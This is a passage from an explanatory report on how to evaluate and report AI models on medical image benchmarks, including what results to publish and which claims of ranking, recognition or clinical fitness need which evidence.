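- **Paired results and their uncertainty.** Miller recommends giving the number of questions, the number of independent groups they come from, the paired differences and their standard errors. Publishing the result for every item would let readers calculate the rest.
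- **How the tester ran the model.** This means the exact version, date, prompts, settings and number of runs.

Asadi and colleagues call for private question sets, which are harder to memorise. But outsiders can't inspect these sets for cues, so their publishers have even more reason to release the no-image and options-only scores.

Gu and colleagues go further and combine five stress tests into a single robustness score. This seems unwise because one component counts any drop in accuracy without the image as fragility, which would lower the score of a radiologist who correctly relied on the image.

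### Which claims need which evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model ranks above another on this benchmark | Both models' answers to the same items, a paired difference with its interval, and a correction for the number of models compared |
| The model can recognise a finding | Free-text answers with and without the image, swaps or erasures that change the finding, and doctors' results on the same images |
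| The model is fit for clinical use | A study of the intended task, with the hospital's own patients and staff, that measures errors and their consequences |

Ranking models doesn't require evidence of recognition, but it does require testing whether the gaps between their scores are statistically significant. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only total scores, so item-by-item results might have revealed significant differences between some of these models.

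A claim about what a model can recognise should specify the finding, because a model that recognises pneumonia may miss a collapsed lung. The 500 invented items could support a claim that the image helps this model choose answers, but they would probably contain too few examples of any one condition to show that the model can diagnose it.

To judge whether a model is fit for clinical use, a hospital also needs to know how often the model raises false alarms on the hospital's own mix of normal and abnormal films, what happens when an image is poor or missing, and whether doctors notice the model's mistakes. None of these tests measure those things.
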